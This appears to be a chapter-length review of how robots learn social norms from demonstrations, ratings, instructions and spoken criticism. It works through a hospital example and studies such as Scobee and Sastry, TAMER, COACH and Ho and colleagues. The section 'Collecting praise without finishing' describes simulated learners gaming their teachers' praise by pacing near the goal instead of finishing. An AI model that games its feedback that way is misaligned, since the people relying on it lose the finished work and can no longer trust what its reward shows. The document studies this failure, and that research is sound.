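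This takes two lines of arithmetic at the fork. In a large building, the number of operations in each round of a standard exact solver grows with the cube of the number of states. Newer methods replace the table of values with neural networks and run the inner loop for only a few iterations per update. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

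Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the softmax policy describes both a person who values some randomness for its own sake and a person who always chooses the best option but sees a private, random reason for or against each one. States and actions alone cannot distinguish the two. The difference matters to a norm learner because a nurse who cuts through the room once may have been careless, or she may have heard someone inside call for help, in which case the norm may not have applied.

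### A lower bound and no upper bound

The table gives the likelihood of the nurse's detours under different penalties, with β = 1.

| Penalty c | One detour | Ten detours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | less than 0.000000000001 |
| 2.79 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The likelihood rises steeply until the penalty c reaches about 5, then flattens but never falls, so the demonstrations set a soft lower bound on c but no upper bound. One detour is good evidence that the norm has some force, but almost no evidence of how much. Ten detours favour a penalty of 10 over a penalty of 5 by 2.8 to 1, compared with 1.1 to 1 for a single detour. Even a hundred detours would do little to distinguish penalties between 10 and 20.

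The maximum-likelihood estimate of c is therefore infinite. If the robot keeps taking gradient steps after a single detour, c reaches about 9.7 after a thousand steps and 16.6 after a million, so its estimate depends on when it stops.

A Bayesian learner gets a finite estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on the prior. If the robot initially considers every penalty from 0 to 20 equally likely, the median of its distribution after one detour is 11.4. If the range were 0 to 100, the same detour would give a median of 51.4.

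A violation would supply the missing upper bound. If the nurse took the detour nine times and cut through once, the likelihood would peak at c = 4.98, because that is the penalty at which a Boltzmann-rational walker cuts through one time in ten. The robot would also have to know β, since this figure depends on it. So a teacher who sometimes breaks the norm reveals more about its strength than one who never does.

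The nurse can also reveal an upper bound on the penalty by risking entry to the room, even if she never enters it. A third route might pass the open door and reach the goal at step 5, with a 10% chance that she stumbles into the room at the first step. This route is worth 6.56 − 0.1c, so if she prefers it to the detour, she probably puts the penalty below 12.5.

More varied demonstrations improve the lower bound. A detour in the second hospital favours a penalty of 10 over a penalty of 5 by 3.2 to 1, because complying there means taking a longer corridor. Melo and Lopes let the learner choose which states to ask the expert about, focusing on those where knowing the right action would be most informative. A robot unsure whether c was 5 or 10 could ask about the longer corridor instead of watching the same short detour again.

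### The violations nobody shows

Even a lower bound requires some temptation to break the norm. The examination room lies on the quickest route, so avoiding it takes effort and needs an explanation. Most places a nurse never enters are not on her way to anything. Suppose that at another junction she can follow a corridor that reaches the goal at step 7 or go through a storeroom and reach it at step 12. With no norm about the storeroom, the corridor is worth 5.31 and the other route 3.14, so she would still take the corridor about 90% of the time. Seeing her do so raises the odds of a ban on the storeroom by a factor of at most 1.11. One detour round the examination room can raise the odds of a ban there by a factor of 17, and the robot would need to watch 27 walks past the storeroom to get as much evidence.

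Demonstrations reveal prohibitions less clearly than prescriptions. When a nurse stops at a door to announce herself, the robot sees the prescribed action and when she performs it. When she obeys a prohibition, the robot sees only what she does instead. On every walk she also refrains from hundreds of other actions, some because they are forbidden and most because they would be pointless.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, describe the same problem on a grid. If some cells in the upper left are forbidden and no reasonable path goes near them, the demonstrations contain no sign of the ban. They therefore report only how many false constraints their method adds, not how many true ones it misses. This is a fair way to compare algorithms on path-finding, but it leaves out an important kind of error for a robot that will work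 among people, since a later errand may take the robot through those cells.

A robot can distinguish a forbidden room from one that is merely out of the way by comparing what people do in different contexts. If the nurse cuts through the examination room when it is empty but walks around it during an examination, the room is evidently useful to her and something about the examination keeps her out. If half of the walks took place during examinations and the robot didn't record which ones, it would see her enter half of the time and estimate a single penalty of 2.79, which is too low during examinations and too high when the room is empty.

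### Inferring hard constraints

Scobee and Sastry treat norms of this kind as hard constraints and ask which ones best explain the demonstrations. The learner already has the task's reward and a model of the environment, so it can predict what people would do if nothing were forbidden. Forbidding a state, an action or a feature removes every route that contains it, and the remaining routes become more probable. The best constraint removes the most probability without ruling out any route that somebody took.

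At the fork, a ban on the room rules out the short route, which would otherwise have a probability of 0.942, so the likelihood of the detour rises from 0.058 to 1. The method does not have to estimate a penalty, so the lack of an upper bound on the penalty does not affect the calculation, but only because the method assumes that the norm is absolute.

If the learner could forbid any combination of states and actions, it would fit the demonstrations best by forbidding everything it had not seen. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when the next one barely improves the match between predicted and observed routes. The first two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and longer lists remove at least 63% as much as the best list of the same length.

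A test of the method used a simulated 9-by-9 grid and 100 demonstrations from an agent that obeyed the hidden constraints. The algorithm identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was in the bottom-right corner and an agent would rarely make that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, the algorithm matched the observed routes closely by adding constraints that did not exist.

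Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They first learned an ordinary walking reward from people crossing the empty space, then looked for constraints that would explain the detours. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three cells elsewhere. The volunteers had a direct reason to go round, which made this an easier case than a norm about places they did not want to enter.

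Two of the method's assumptions are hard to satisfy for social norms. One is that demonstrators never violate a constraint. A single violation in the data rules the constraint out, so after nine detours and one short cut, the robot would conclude that people may enter. The other is that the task reward is known in advance. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, and that methods in this family generally assume a known reward to avoid this ambiguity.

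### Norms as learned penalties

Glazier and colleagues drop the requirement that demonstrators never break the norm. They keep the known task reward and subtract a learned penalty for each feature. The gradient is the same as in the fork example: a feature's penalty rises when the model predicts more of that feature than the demonstrations contain. States and actions also count as features, so each 9-by-9 grid has 92 features: 81 cells, 8 moves and 3 colour categories.

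The main experiments gave a penalty of 50 for each forbidden item, a penalty of 4 for each ordinary step, and a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. The researchers drew ten sets of 100 simulated demonstrations. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, the new method matched or beat the old one at avoiding false constraints and reproducing the demonstrated routes. On random grids, it almost never added a nonexistent constraint, even when each move had a 10% chance of failing and moving the agent at random.

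These measures cover the location of the norms and the resulting behaviour, but not whether the method recovered the penalty of 50. The flat likelihood at the fork gives some reason to doubt that it did, because a penalty somewhat smaller than five times the goal's value would produce nearly the same routes. A robot could therefore pass both tests and still misjudge how strong the norm is when something more valuable is at stake.

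Glazier and colleagues also tested whether penalties carry over to a new place, as a norm about "examination in progress" would have to. They learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then changed the layout and gave the learner 50 new demonstrations. Over 50 repetitions, learners that started with the old penalties learned faster, earned more reward and came closer to the demonstrated behaviour than learners that started without them. A penalty on a colour can transfer because the colour means the same thing on both grids, whereas a penalty on a particular cell may be wrong when the layout changes.

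### Pac-Man and the ghosts

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) used only demonstrations to teach a Pac-Man player not to eat ghosts, a norm that requires giving up points. The player collects dots for 10 points each and avoids ghosts, but for a short time after eating a special capsule it can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers generated 100 demonstrations with a program that lost 1,000 points for eating a ghost, and they made it move randomly 3% of the time to imitate human error.

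The learner applied Abbeel and Ng's kind of IRL to four features, and the weights it found are easy to compare with those from ordinary play:

| Feature | Ordinary play | Play that spares ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +2.44 | +2.84 |
| Winning | +138.80 | +55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | +282.49 | −970.59 |
| Losing | −949.17 | −234.34 |

The weight on eating ghosts changed from a reward to a penalty, so the learner had learned the norm, but it overestimated the norm's strength. Relative to a dot, the learned penalty for eating a ghost is about 342 to 1, while the penalty behind the demonstrations was at most 100 to 1. This made little difference in play. A policy trained on the learned weights ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,268.52 points, where a player that eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370. A policy trained only on the game's own points averaged 1,675.86.

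This prohibition was unusually easy to detect because sparing a ghost meant giving up 200 points. If ghosts had been worth nothing, a program that ignored them would have looked much like one that was forbidden to eat them.

Noothigattu and colleagues then trained a third component to choose between the two policies at each move, with a setting λ for how much the norm counts relative to the score. When λ was at most 0.215 the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. At moderate settings it followed the norm-abiding policy only while a ghost was edible and played for points the rest of the time. In effect, it had learned when the norm applies. But the researchers still had to choose λ, and because the change was so sharp, a small error in λ could take the agent from eating almost no ghosts to eating many.

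*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) questions whether a policy that avoids eating ghosts should be called ethical. By Malle and colleagues' definition, avoiding ghosts is not even a norm, since no community demands it. Demonstrations show a robot that people follow a rule, but the robot has to assume that they also expect one another to follow it.

### Giving way in a doorway

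Social navigation, in which a robot moves among pedestrians without disturbing them, is one of the more practical uses of IRL. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot and a person approaching a narrow doorway from opposite sides. A neural network used an overhead view, the recent paths of both, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal to predict a reward for each cell of a 60-by-60 grid covering 6 metres by 6 metres. The network was again trained on the difference between the cells the expert visited and the cells the current reward would lead the robot to visit.

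The researchers had only 15 demonstrations, which left most of the grid unvisited. To fill the gaps, they generated extra routes from six random points near each original starting point. These routes made rewards vary erratically between neighbouring cells, so the researchers added a smoothing term. They also marked any pause of more than three seconds as a deliberate stop. Otherwise, the expert would have seemed to be always moving, and the robot could not have learned to wait.

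Kathuria and colleagues report that the robot learned to yield to the oncoming person and avoid deadlock. Yielding is a prescribed action that visibly delays whoever yields, so demonstrations suit it well. The extra routes are also guesses about cells the expert never entered. They helped the robot get around walls and other obstacles, but they could not show whether the expert had avoided a stretch of open floor out of courtesy or had no reason to cross it.

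Other researchers skip the reward and learn the movements directly. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (2026) combines learning from whole trajectories with a compact description of the crowd that includes how people affect one another. The method avoids the repeated planning of IRL and may be enough for moving through a crowd that resembles the training data. But it does not produce a penalty that a robot could weigh against an urgent delivery or reuse in a building with a longer corridor.

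## What praise and criticism reveal about norms

Demonstrations gave the robot at the fork a lower bound on the entry penalty c but no upper bound. Criticism might provide an upper bound, since people can object more strongly to a serious violation than to a minor one. Suppose the robot rolls into the examination room and the nurse, who rates its moves on a keypad, enters −2.2. What the robot learns about c depends on what it assumes the rating measures.

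### One rating, several penalties

Suppose c is really 5 and the nurse's rating is the advantage of entering under the best policy. The short route is then worth 3.1 and the detour 5.31, so the rating is −2.2.

A standard reinforcement learner would treat the rating as a reward. It would set the penalty at 2.2 and value the short route at 8.1 − 2.2 = 5.9. Because this is more than 5.31, the robot would go in again. The nurse would enter −2.2 again, which matches the robot's estimate, so repeating the criticism would never keep it out. With a nurse who rates in this way, such a robot always sets the penalty 2.79 too low, so it stays out only if c is above 5.57, twice the real threshold.

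A robot that reads the rating f as an advantage solves a different equation:

f = (8.1 − c) − 5.31, so c = 2.79 − f = 5

It recovers the true penalty from one rating and takes the detour. A robot could also assume that the rating applies to the whole trip, including the delivery. Then 8.1 − c = −2.2, so c = 10.3. The table compares these interpretations and adds a robot that notes only that the nurse disapproved. The last column is for the second hospital, where the penalty has to exceed 5.81.

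| Reading of −2.2 | Inferred c | 7-step detour | 15-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step | 2.2 | enters | enters |
| Advantage under the best policy | 5 | goes round | enters |
| Worth of the whole trip | 10.3 | goes round | goes round |
| "Wrong", whatever the size | above 2.79 | goes round | depends on the prior |

Reading the nurse's ratings as advantages gives the correct c only if the ratings and the robot's rewards are in the same units. If the nurse used a scale from −50 to 50, the robot would also have to learn a conversion factor.

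### Reward or predicted approval

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, shows what it means to treat ratings as reward. After each step, it moves its estimate of the Q-value towards the rating plus the discounted value of the next state:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (f + γV(s′))

The learning rate α sets how far one rating moves the estimate. Because the algorithm adds up future ratings, the teacher has to give ratings whose total is highest for the right behaviour.

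TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, assumes instead that the teacher has already considered the consequences of the action. It learns a model H of the teacher's ratings and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, describe the original version, whose update amounts to

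w ← w + α · (f − H) · Δφ, with H = w · Δφ

Here w are the weights and Δφ is the change in features that the action causes. At the fork, with α = 0.5 and all weights starting at zero, a single rating of −2.2 lowers the predicted rating for entering to −1.1. The predicted rating for the detour is still 0, so the robot takes the detour.

TAMER gets the fork right without estimating c, but it doesn't learn how to weigh the norm against anything else. The same prediction would keep the robot out of the room during an emergency until somebody rated that case. Knox and Stone later tried planning ahead with the learned ratings. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) write in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this requires a model of the environment and special treatment of how a task ends.

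TAMER also has trouble with a teacher who rates each step by its immediate reward. Most steps along a corridor would earn 0, which gives a learner no basis for choosing a direction unless it looks ahead to the 10 at the goal. Shah and colleagues tested this on a simulated 10-by-10 grid, in ten runs of 150 episodes. TAMER did poorly with immediate rewards and had some difficulty with advantages, while Q-learning did well with both and with right-or-wrong signals. The simulated teachers followed each scheme perfectly, so the results show which learners suit which teachers, but not how people teach.

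### Praise that depends on the learner

In an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people gave the same action praise or criticism depending on what the learner had done before. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, and the researchers compared the workers' ratings of its first step, given on a scale from −50 to 50.

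| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

These ratings are a problem for methods, such as TAMER, that assume a rating depends only on the state and the action. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people rate an action by its advantage relative to the learner's current policy. This explains why the formerly bad dogs earned praise, but it doesn't fit the other dogs as well. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but workers rated these dogs lowest on average, though not significantly lower than the good dogs. Workers may have compared the step with the correct one as well as with the dog's past behaviour.

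Comparing the robot with its own habits also changes the calculation at the fork. If the robot currently enters with probability p, the advantage of entering is

f = (1 − p) · (2.79 − c)

With c = 5, a robot that enters half the time gets a rating of −1.1, and one that enters nine times out of ten gets −0.2. A robot that always enters gets 0, so the one that breaks the norm most often receives no criticism. To recover c, the learner has to divide the rating by 1 − p, where p is the robot's probability of entering, before using the earlier equation. This method fails when p is 1. Hsiung and colleagues (2022) simulated both teachers who judge the learner's current policy and teachers who ignore it.

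MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), avoids this calculation because it does not estimate a reward function. It uses the rating to adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

The gradient ∇π(a | s) is the direction in which the action becomes more likely. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, and criticism moves them the opposite way. Suppose the robot is equally likely to enter or take the detour at the fork, θ is its preference for the detour in a softmax policy, and α is 1. A rating of −1.1 for entering raises the probability of the detour from 50% to about 63%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the approach to deep learning.

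Under the advantage reading, a teacher can praise a poor action that improves on the learner's habits, then criticise the same action once the learner can do better. For example, a nurse might say "better" when a robot that used to stop in the examination room passes straight through it, even though passing through is still a violation. This praise is risky for norm learning because a robot that took "better" to mean "allowed" would learn the opposite of the norm.

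Praise should also taper off as the learner improves, because the advantage of an action falls to zero once the learner always takes it. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that this tapering can undo what TAMER has learned. They trained a wheeled robot with many quick rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it a single reward. The robot then moved forward, because the small reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still. In COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. COACH learned five behaviours on the same robot, each in under two minutes, but the only trainer was a co-author of the paper who deliberately used the strategies COACH supports.

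Shah and colleagues identified a flaw in COACH's update, which ignores the discount factor. In their small example, the best move is left when γ is above 0.6 and right when it is below, but COACH behaves as if γ were always 1. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γ^t. They argue that it converges for immediate rewards, right-or-wrong signals and advantages, although possibly only to a local optimum.

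### Right, wrong or silent

A learner can also ignore the size of a rating and treat it as evidence that the action was right or wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute this approach to policy shaping, an algorithm by Griffith and colleagues (2013), and to SABL, by Loftin and colleagues. In a simple version, the teacher judges each action correctly with probability C. After n₊ positive and n₋ negative judgements of entering the room, Bayes' rule gives

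odds that entering is wrong = prior odds × (C / (1 − C))^(n₋ − n₊)

With C = 0.9 and even prior odds, three criticisms raise the odds to 729 to 1. If the nurse then presses the wrong button once, the odds fall to 81 to 1. They still strongly favor the same conclusion, whereas Scobee and Sastry's method discarded a hard constraint after a single observed violation.

The robot learns only that the penalty c exceeds 2.79, no matter how certain it becomes that entering is wrong, and harsher criticism doesn't raise that bound. To learn the strength of a norm from ratings, a robot therefore has to take the size of the ratings into account.

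It may also mistake inefficiency for a violation. In the earlier example, the route through the storeroom is slower, so even with no norm about the storeroom, its advantage is 3.14 − 5.31, or about −2.2. Walking in on an examination gets the same rating. A robot that reads the rating as an advantage can work out that the delay accounts for all of it. A robot that registers only "wrong" can't tell whether the storeroom is off limits or the route is just slow, and one that reads the rating as a reward will wrongly infer a penalty of 2.2.

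The nurse will often say nothing. Q-learning would treat silence as a reward of 0, while TAMER and COACH make no update. SABL instead learns how often the teacher gives praise and criticism, so it can use silence as evidence. Suppose a nurse praises half of the robot's correct moves and criticises 90% of its wrong ones. Silence then follows a correct move with probability 0.5 and a wrong one with probability 0.1, so it favours "correct" by 5 to 1. If the nurse instead praises 80% of correct moves and criticises only 20% of wrong ones, silence favours "wrong" by 4 to 1.

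The robot has to learn which kind of teacher it has, and the teacher may change. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, report that people tend to give more reward than punishment, and less feedback as training goes on. Prohibitions may follow a different pattern, since people rarely praise a visitor for not walking in on an examination. If a nurse's prompt praise has taught a robot to treat her silence as disapproval, the robot could wrongly infer that she disapproves when it obeys a prohibition and she says nothing.

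### Collecting praise without finishing

Learners that treat praise as reward can find ways to collect it without doing the job. Suppose the nurse gives 1 for each correct step and 0 otherwise, and these ratings are the robot's only reward. One step from the goal, finishing earns 1 and ends the task. Stepping back and then forward again, forever, earns

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … ≈ 4.7

so the robot paces outside the door. Shah and colleagues prove that maximising ratings of this kind leads to the behaviour the teacher wants, but their proof adds up praise over an endless episode. A delivery ends at the goal, and so does the praise.

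This is the same fault that made Neufeld and colleagues' merchant procrastinate, but here the teacher creates it by praising good steps. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues used such loops to find out what people mean by their ratings. A teacher who intends her ratings as incentives should avoid creating a loop, or remove it when the learner exploits it, while one who intends them as comments on whether each step was right has no reason to notice it.

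In the first experiment, 39 people rated moves by cartoon dogs on a 3-by-3 grid. The dogs had to follow a path from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right and stay out of a garden that covered the other four squares. Each of 24 dogs made one move, which people rated on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1). A dog that followed the path nearly to the house and returned through the garden would have collected a net +1.20 per lap on average. Based on each person's own view of what dogs prefer, 36 of the 39 had created at least one profitable loop. Most also thought that a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing, so they did not assume that dogs were indifferent to later praise.

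In a follow-up with 80 people, the researchers replaced the mixed scale with either purely physical rewards and punishments, such as treats and shocks, or purely verbal ones. Loops appeared in the ratings of 36 out of 40 people with the physical scale and 35 out of 40 with the verbal one. People apparently used even treats and shocks to comment on the dog's behaviour. Relatedly, Sarin, Ho and colleagues report in *Punishment* that people expect punishments that communicate disapproval without making the offender worse off to work as well as ones that do make the offender worse off.

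When people trained a single dog that improved over time, the loops earned less reward. The long loop still earned +0.67 after two days of perfect behaviour, and *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier account of some of the same data, reports that 24 of 37 people gave a positive total. In another experiment, after seven days of perfect behaviour, the loop earned only +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People still gave about 0.43 for each correct step before the last. The decline in the loop's reward fits the idea that people compare a learner with its own past, but if their feedback strictly reflected advantage, the praise should have vanished. In the two-day experiment, people's estimates of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, which gives some support to the assumption that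 teachers can track a learner's policy.

The most direct test let people train learners that actually responded. Ho and colleagues assigned 180 people to six kinds of learner, four that maximised ratings as reward and two that inferred the intended behaviour. The inference used

P(π* | ratings) ∝ P(π*) · Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

where π* is the policy the teacher may have in mind and the product runs over all the ratings so far. This resembles the right-or-wrong calculation at the fork, but it evaluates whole policies, so one rating can affect what the learner does elsewhere. After ten rounds of training, all six kinds of learner mostly stayed on the path, but only the two that inferred the intended behaviour reliably went into the house. The others kept collecting praise along the path.

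These learners could be trained, since simulated teachers who rewarded mainly the final step succeeded with all six kinds. But the human teachers did not reduce their praise for the earlier steps when a learner exploited it, and they gave slightly more to the reward-maximising learners that planned ahead. The pattern was broadly the same when the learners stopped making random moves, and when the researchers presented them as preschool children instead of dogs.

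This is strong evidence against treating ratings as reward, but it doesn't show that everyone rates actions as right or wrong. In the first experiment, a cluster of 15 people roughly did so, but another 16 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" before teaching the full route, or may have expected the dog to recognise types of square. Such ratings may be especially useful to a norm learner because they separate obeying the norm from making progress. For example, a nurse who says "good" to a robot waiting outside an examination room may not care whether waiting is the quickest plan.

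One of the two successful learners considered only the 398 policies that would be optimal for some assignment of rewards (+1, 0 or −1) to the squares. The other treated all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely, and people taught it the full task more successfully. Requiring the ratings to fit a reward function therefore didn't help in this task. The grid may have been too small to show the benefit, which would come from applying a norm to places the learner had not yet visited.

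### Criticism in words

A spoken remark can identify what the teacher objects to, which a number cannot. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, turn remarks into rewards by extracting two things from each: its sentiment, a score for how positive or negative it is, and the features it concerns. They model the sentiment ζ (zeta) as

ζ ~ Normal(f · w, σ²)

In this formula, f is a list of features, w holds the reward weights, and σ² is the noise variance. Learning is then a Bayesian linear regression that finds weights that explain the sentiment.

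The features depend on the type of remark. "Good job" evaluates what the learner just did, so f counts the features of the learner's whole route. "You should have gone to the living room" names an alternative, so f counts the features of that action. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is descriptive and names the relevant feature directly.

In the hospital, suppose the two features are "reached the goal" and "entered during an examination", and the robot starts out knowing neither weight. It delivers its load by the short route, and the nurse says "not a good move", with a sentiment of −10. With the settings that Sumers and colleagues used, a prior variance of 25 and a noise variance of ½, both weights drop to −9.6, so the robot now penalizes deliveries as much as intrusions. If she instead says "I don't like you going in during an examination" with the same sentiment, the weight on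 entering drops to −9.8 and the weight on the goal stays at 0. If the robot had already learned the goal's weight, it would attribute either complaint to the intrusion, but with more features it would still have to work out which of the others had caused the complaint.

The regression assumes that the sentiment of an evaluative remark reflects the value of everything the learner did. This is similar to the interpretation in the table that gave c as 10.3 instead of 5. The regression has no term for a better route the learner could have taken, so when a nurse criticises a trip that was worthwhile but not the best, the robot will overestimate the penalty.

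To see how people teach in words, Sumers and colleagues paired 208 online participants in a game. In each pair, one person steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and the other, who knew what each shape was worth, sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Evaluative remarks appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive remarks in 34%, and remarks about what the learner should have done in only 6%. Teachers relied more on description at first and moved to evaluation as the learners improved. They probably named few alternatives because describing a whole route was harder than saying which shapes were valuable. At the fork, by contrast, "go round" would be easy to say.

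The researchers then let 148 new people teach three artificial learners. The scores are percentages of the best possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on the literal sentiment | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on earlier conversations | 35.0 |
| Regression with added assumptions about conversation | 42.8 |
| Human learners in the first experiment | 44.3 |

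Human learners had the advantage of seeing their score. Unlike the literal learner, the best artificial learner treated a neutral mention such as "pink circles" as praise and lowered the weights of features that the teacher had not mentioned. In a separate test on remarks from many teachers, the learner scored 58.2 with only descriptive remarks and 50.4 with only evaluative ones, so naming the feature helped.

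Those assumptions suit a game about finding valuable objects better than they suit teaching norms. When someone is teaching a norm, "The examination room!" is more likely to be a warning than a recommendation, and a robot that took it as praise would enter the room. The neural network also failed on some descriptive remarks with negative sentiment, which were rare in its training data. People who teach prohibitions would often use such remarks, so a system that learns norms would need to train on conversations in which teachers say what they don't want.

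## An algorithm for teachers who both instruct and evaluate

A nurse training the hospital robot would probably both tell it the right action and judge the actions it chose. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Chi and Malle asked people to teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. The robot proposed actions, and the teachers could either instruct it or evaluate its proposals. Of the teachers, 89.5% used both methods. They adapted their choice to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far.

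### When people instruct and when they evaluate

Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, note that Chi and Malle's teachers instructed less often as the robot made fewer inappropriate responses. They found a similar pattern in their own study, which used six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. The arm added an ingredient correctly in two and made a mistake in the other four. In one version of the study, 32 people had to choose between evaluating the arm's behaviour as good or bad and instructing it by naming a movement such as "open gripper". They tended to instruct after mistakes and evaluate after successes.

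Participants partly departed from this pattern when the arm poured dishwasher pods into the salad, which they rated as the worst error. They gave good-or-bad ratings more often for it than for the other mistakes. One participant explained that the problem was "not about movements" because the robot didn't know a concept, and a series of instructions would be a poor way to teach it. Walking in on an examination is a similar mistake, because the robot can move well and still not know the rule. People who teach norms may therefore evaluate serious violations more often than the pattern suggests, though this evidence comes from a single video of a robot that never responded to its teachers.

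In the other version, 30 people typed whatever they liked. They wrote more about mistakes than about successes, but many said only what had gone wrong, not how to fix it. A few encouraged the robot after it failed to pick up the tomatoes, for example with "you'll get it next time". A learner that scored this message by its tone would count it as praise for the failure.

Teaching a robot can also affect how much people trust it. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people either to teach a virtual robot or to supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making frequent mistakes to behaving almost flawlessly. Its early mistakes damaged the teachers' trust less than the supervisors'. The teachers also trusted the robot more on additional tasks and took more credit for its improvement, even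 when it learned slowly. Because the experimenters controlled the robot's performance, some of this credit was probably undeserved.

Trust matters to a norm learner because, in Chi and Malle's earlier work, it influenced whether people instructed or evaluated. Two nurses who trust the robot to different degrees may respond to the same mistake differently, one with an instruction and the other with an evaluation. A nurse who overestimates what she has taught the robot might also stop correcting it too soon.

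### Instructions and descriptions

A teacher who can speak freely may also describe what matters, as in "I don't like you going in during an examination". In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a description is more useful than an instruction. In their example, a guide advises tourists picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds of mushroom, combining three colours with three textures, and a mushroom's worth is the sum of the values of its colour and texture.

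The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2". The instruction applies only where spotted red mushrooms grow, and anywhere else a literal-minded tourist picks at random. The description reveals only one of six values, but it applies in every patch. The usefulness of a message is

U = (1/H) · U_now + (1 − 1/H) · U_later

The horizon H is the number of patches the tourist will visit. The guide sees only the first patch, and U_now is the tourist's expected reward there. U_later is the average expected reward over all 84 possible patches of three mushrooms.

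When H is 1, only the visible patch counts, and an instruction works best because it can always pick out the best mushroom. When H is 4, the unseen patches account for three quarters of the weight, and descriptions do better. With five mushrooms in each patch instead of three, instructions had a larger advantage at short horizons, because a single description is less likely to identify the best of five.

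Sumers and colleagues then had 99 people advise 28 tourists each, choosing their messages from menus. These people mostly gave instructions to tourists who were visiting one patch and descriptions to those who would go on alone, and more than nine in ten used both kinds of message. Similarly, if the nurse is staying with the robot, "go round" may be all it needs, but if the robot is moving to the second hospital tomorrow, she should tell it about examinations.

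A learner can get more out of an instruction by asking which rewards would have made it good advice. When Sumers and colleagues' artificial learner interpreted the 2,772 messages this way, its expected reward in future patches was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for a literal learner. The expected reward rose by 0.42 on average for instructions but fell by 0.07 for descriptions. This learner inferred the horizon along with the rewards. Versions that always assumed a horizon of 1 or 4 scored 0.83 and 0.91, respectively.

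### One reward function for both signals

Hsiung and colleagues also infer rewards from instructions, but their learner accepts numerical scores as well. The teacher can switch between the two at any step, and both adjust the same reward function, which has one weight for each of the five cell colours.

Each time the weights change, the learner solves the MDP again with what Hsiung and colleagues call the softmax Bellman operator:

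Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ · Σ π(b | s′) · Q(s′, b)]

The sum is an average of the Q-values in the next state, weighted by the robot's softmax policy π. Maximum entropy IRL uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials instead. The robot then acts according to the softmax of its new Q-values until the teacher responds again.

The softmax also makes it possible to learn from the response, because the policy changes smoothly with the weights. If the robot always took the action with the highest Q-value, a small change in a weight would usually leave its behaviour unchanged, which would not show which way to move the weight. The program records every calculation between the weights and the policy, then works backwards through the record to find how much each weight affects the probability of an action.

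The learner uses these effects to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the weights fit the teacher's signals. When the teacher names the right action a_f,

instruction loss = −log π(a_f | s)

The learner stores the instructions and adds up their losses. Minimising the total is the same as maximising the likelihood of a set of one-step demonstrations. When the teacher instead gives a score f for the action a that the robot took,

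score loss = −f · log π(a | s)

A score of +2 has the same effect as two instructions to take the action, a score of 0 has no effect, and a negative score makes the action less likely. COACH changes a policy in the same direction, but this learner changes the reward weights and then plans a new policy from them.

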